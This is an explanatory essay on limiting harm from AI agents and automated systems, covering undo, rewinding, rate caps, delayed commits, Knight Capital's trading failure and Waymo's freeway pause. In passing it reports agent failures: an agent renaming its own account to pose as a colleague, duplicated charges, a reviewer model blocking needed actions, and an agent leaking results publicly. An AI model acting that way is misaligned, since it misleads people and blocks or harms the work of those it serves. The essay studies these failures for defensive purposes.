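With a holding period of *h* minutes, the bound becomes *a* × (*t* − *h*) × *L*, if stopping the agent also cancels the payments still waiting. If the hold lasts at least as long as it takes to stop the agent, the shop loses nothing.

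The bound is only useful if *L* is reasonably small. If one command can erase the customer database, *L* is the value of the database, and neither a rate cap nor a halt will help much. The cap also has to cover all copies of the agent together, since a thousand copies each issuing 20 refunds a minute would issue 20,000 a minute.

### Judging the result instead of the command

People are poor at judging an agent's commands in advance. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than 14% of the dangerous ones. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting the agent act first and asking the user to judge the result, which is often easier. This is safe only if the user can reverse a bad result or the damage is small, so the paper's open-source software, also called GoEX, supports both undo and "damage confinement".

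When a user asks an agent to post a message on Slack, GoEX looks in a table for a command that would delete the message. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether the command worked so that it can use that result next time. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

GoEX can keep a database change provisional until the user accepts it or rolls it back. This is more reliable than a reversal written by a model, but it is slower, and other users may have to wait. GoEX also keeps earlier versions of files.

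An email can be unsent only for a short time, so GoEX limits the agent's permissions instead. It gives the agent only the passwords and keys for the service that the user's request mentions, so an agent asked to post on Slack can't access the user's bank account. A user could also let the agent read emails but not send them.

Patil and colleagues accept that some work is better checked beforehand. They suggest tasting a cake rather than checking its recipe, but for an audit report they suggest checking the process that produced it. Their paper describes a design and gives no measurements of how well it works.

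### Rewinding an agent

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured what undoing an agent's steps can achieve. The software saves the project's files and the agent's context (the text the model works from) at each step. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier step. The software restores the files and context from that step, and the agent continues with a note about what went wrong.

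On 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also continued 50 runs that had failed repeatedly, each with and without rewinding. Of these, 30% succeeded with rewinding, compared with 8% without it.

In one task, an agent using a smaller model ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately damaged test files it was supposed to preserve. Without rewinding, the agent made new damaged files that did not match the originals. With rewinding, it recovered the originals and kept its earlier repairs.

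The software has to restore the files and the context together. When it rewound the agent's context but left the files as they were, the success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding, presumably because the context no longer matched the files. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, only slightly better than no rewinding.

Unlike many real agents, these had an automatic test that showed them the first requirement they had failed. The improvement was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind restores only the project's files, so it cannot undo a network request or a change in an outside service.

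The researchers also had a second model review each action in advance. With GPT-5.4, agents finished markedly fewer tasks with this review than without it, perhaps because the reviewer blocked actions that the tasks needed. But the experiment measured only whether agents finished their tasks, so it didn't count any harm the reviewer prevented outside those tasks.

### Why undo often disappoints

Reports from real use are much less encouraging. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features, such as undo, saved checkpoints and logs, in 38 agent systems. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. The rest were unclear. Undoing the agent's changes fully worked in only one of the 15 reports of it.

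One user of Aider, a coding tool, undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. A Kilo Code user found that undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the agents it had delegated work to. Most of the reports came from public bug trackers, where people post when something breaks, so one in 15 is not the success rate of undo. Still, relying on undo is risky. Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they showed people what to repair.

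None of the 38 systems offered a general way to reverse an agent's actions in outside services. Researchers have neglected the problem too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 included any way to roll back a mistake.

Undoing an agent's actions also does little to fix a bad plan. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the problem was a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. This may be why removing the note about what went wrong cut AgentRewind's success rate from 87.8% to 51.2%.

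Someone also has to notice a mistake before they can undo it. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence that the agent was wrong before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In another run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent was supposed to message a colleague called Alex Turner with a question. It instead renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Rewinding the agent would not have restored the account's name.

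An agent that doesn't know whether an action worked may repeat it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting a server carry out an action and then dropping the confirmation. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials, for example by charging a customer twice for one subscription.

The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the server can recognise and ignore repeats. This eliminated duplicates in the three tasks whose servers recognised the keys. But six of the 12 tasks had no protection of any kind, so the overall duplicate rate fell only to 45%. The main study used small models, and a better one might check before trying again, but a server without protection will still charge the customer twice if any model repeats the request.

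### Preparing an action and committing it later

Actions that can't be undone can often be delayed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent take reversible actions immediately but holds back irreversible ones. Suppose an agent is booking a holiday. Atomix lets it reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately, because those reservations can be cancelled, but holds the confirmation email until all three have succeeded. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and car and discards the email.

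The researchers tested Atomix on 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because an earlier step had failed. Without protection, all 500 went out. A system that tried to reverse actions afterwards sent 80% of them, and one that restarted from a saved checkpoint sent 40%. Atomix and two older methods sent none, but the older methods needed more custom programming for each tool. In a matching test, Atomix still delivered all 500 valid emails.

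The result depends on someone classifying the actions correctly. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the emails, 60% of the invalid ones went out. Atomix also doesn't check what an email contains, so if all the reservations succeed, it will send the confirmation even if it is addressed to the wrong person.

Catching that kind of mistake requires a holding period in which someone checks the refunds, because a hold without a check only delays the loss. The shop could hold each day's refunds until evening and pay them automatically unless someone objects. A reviewer could then look at only the largest refunds, or notice that there are ten times as many as usual.

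### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Automated trading systems have a longer record than AI agents of acting before anyone reviews their actions. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes one of the worst failures in automated trading.

In July 2012, Knight, a large American broker, installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

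When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated the old function, Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders without stopping. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

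That is about 89,000 trades a minute, with an average loss of about $115 each. These small losses added up to an enormous total because the machine traded fast and nobody stopped it.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as trading began, but their monitoring program could not stop orders and did not display the limits that Knight was exceeding.

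Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the faulty system, so staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to any system that could block orders. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered in about a second. If losses had stayed in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost roughly $140,000. The actual loss would have been somewhat higher, because some orders would already have been sent.

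### Checks before an order and halts after it

The SEC had adopted the market access rule in November 2010 to guard against this kind of failure. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, is clearly wrong in price or size, or looks like a duplicate. Nobody has to approve each order, because a computer can compare a number with a limit almost instantly.

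Exchanges have a separate safeguard, the trading halt, which pauses trading in a stock or in the whole market after a large price move. It gives people time to find out what is happening, but it responds only to errors that move prices. In 75 of the 154 stocks affected, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those 75, the price moved by over 10%, so a halt set at 10% would probably have left most of the 154 stocks trading.

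The Knight case shows how much a firm can lose without a limit, but it is weak evidence that the rule works. The rule was already in force, and Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. Ten months before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one system traded on test data by mistake. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send faulty orders. We also can't tell from one failure how many faulty orders such limits have stopped at other firms, because a blocked order leaves no loss for a regulator to investigate.

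A broker can also measure its risk in dollars. An AI agent's operator can cap the number of emails the agent sends, but has no similar figure for the harm one email could do.

### Waymo leaves the freeway

Sometimes the best way to limit harm is to stop using a system where it fails and keep using it elsewhere. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days after the first incident, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

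Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The pause affected only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In terms of the bound, Waymo cut the number of driverless freeway trips to zero and left the rest of its service almost unchanged.

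A ban on freeways is an imprecise fix, since city streets have construction zones too. But Waymo can enforce it with a map. To avoid only construction zones, the cars would have to recognise them, which they had failed to do.

Deciding when to resume service is harder. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and brought them back gradually from late July after making changes. The cars then entered construction zones again. Waymo said that the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But an average over 270 million miles may not show a problem with one kind of road, and a researcher at MIT told Sataua that the software has changed since the cars drove many of those miles.

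In the same way, a clinic that finds several serious errors in its software's interpreting of Burmese could stop using the software for Burmese and keep it for Spanish.

### Delaying the injection instead of the sentence

A clinic cannot delay every sentence without ruining the conversation, but it can often delay the actions that follow. Suppose a doctor asks through the phone app whether her patient is allergic to penicillin. The app garbles the question, and the patient says no. It is too late to take back the question or the answer, but the doctor can still hold off on the injection.

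Before the injection, she can confirm the allergy another way, by checking his records, showing him a card that a professional translator prepared in advance, or calling an interpreter. If the injection would normally follow after one minute and confirming the allergy takes two, the check comes too late (*c* > *u*). Delaying the injection by two minutes makes the use time (*u*) longer than the check time (*c*) without slowing the conversation.

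| What follows the conversation | How long it can wait | What staff could confirm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a follow-up visit | No need to wait, since staff can change it | Nothing |
| Dispensing new tablets | Usually until the patient collects them | The dose, and how he plans to take them |
| Routine injection | A few minutes | Allergies, by a second route |
| Planned operation | Hours or days | Consent, through a human interpreter |
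| Chest compressions | Not at all | Nothing until they have started |

This resembles how Atomix handles a booking, and it can fail in the same way if staff misjudge what they can reverse. A doctor might treat a prescription as provisional because she can cancel it, even though the pharmacy downstairs fills it within five minutes. Atomix's results do not show how many wrong injections such a pause would prevent.

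A second route also has to be independent of the first. If the doctor repeats the same question through the same app, she may get the same wrong answer. Teach-back and read-back only partly avoid this problem.

Later review cannot undo some harms. If software mistranslates a term for hardened tissue and tells a patient he has multiple sclerosis, he will be frightened at once, and a correction ten minutes later will not undo that fright. Leaks are also hard to undo, as OpenAI found when its agent posted results publicly. Doctors can treat a reaction to a drug, but they can rarely remove the drug. In these cases the only useful limits are those that apply beforehand, such as narrow permissions, a hold before an action takes effect, or a human interpreter for the diagnosis.

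### What the limits cost

Each of these limits slows down work that was going well. If refunds are limited to two a minute, 300 customers who are owed money would wait up to two and a half hours instead of 15 minutes. A clinic that adds two minutes to each of 30 injections a day loses an hour a day. It could lose less time by pausing only when the answer about allergies came through the software and the patient's records don't confirm it.

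Automatic halts also stop systems that are working properly. If a monitor checks an agent every minute and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, it will halt the agent about 1.4 times a day. A shop can tolerate that, but an emergency call centre that uses the agent to translate may not be able to, because a caller whose translation stops halfway through is worse off than one who waits for a human interpreter from the start. The call centre needs a backup that can take over, such as an interpreter on standby.

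A tight limit can trigger false halts. The Knight account with the $2 million limit also held positions from other sources, so an automatic stop would sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading. Staff who see many such halts may raise the limit so high that it no longer protects them.

People who believe they can undo anything an agent does may give it wider permissions and check its work less often. They may then find out only after an accident that the backup is a month old or leaves out half of the system. An organisation can find these problems earlier by regularly restoring a backup to a separate copy of the system and checking what is missing.
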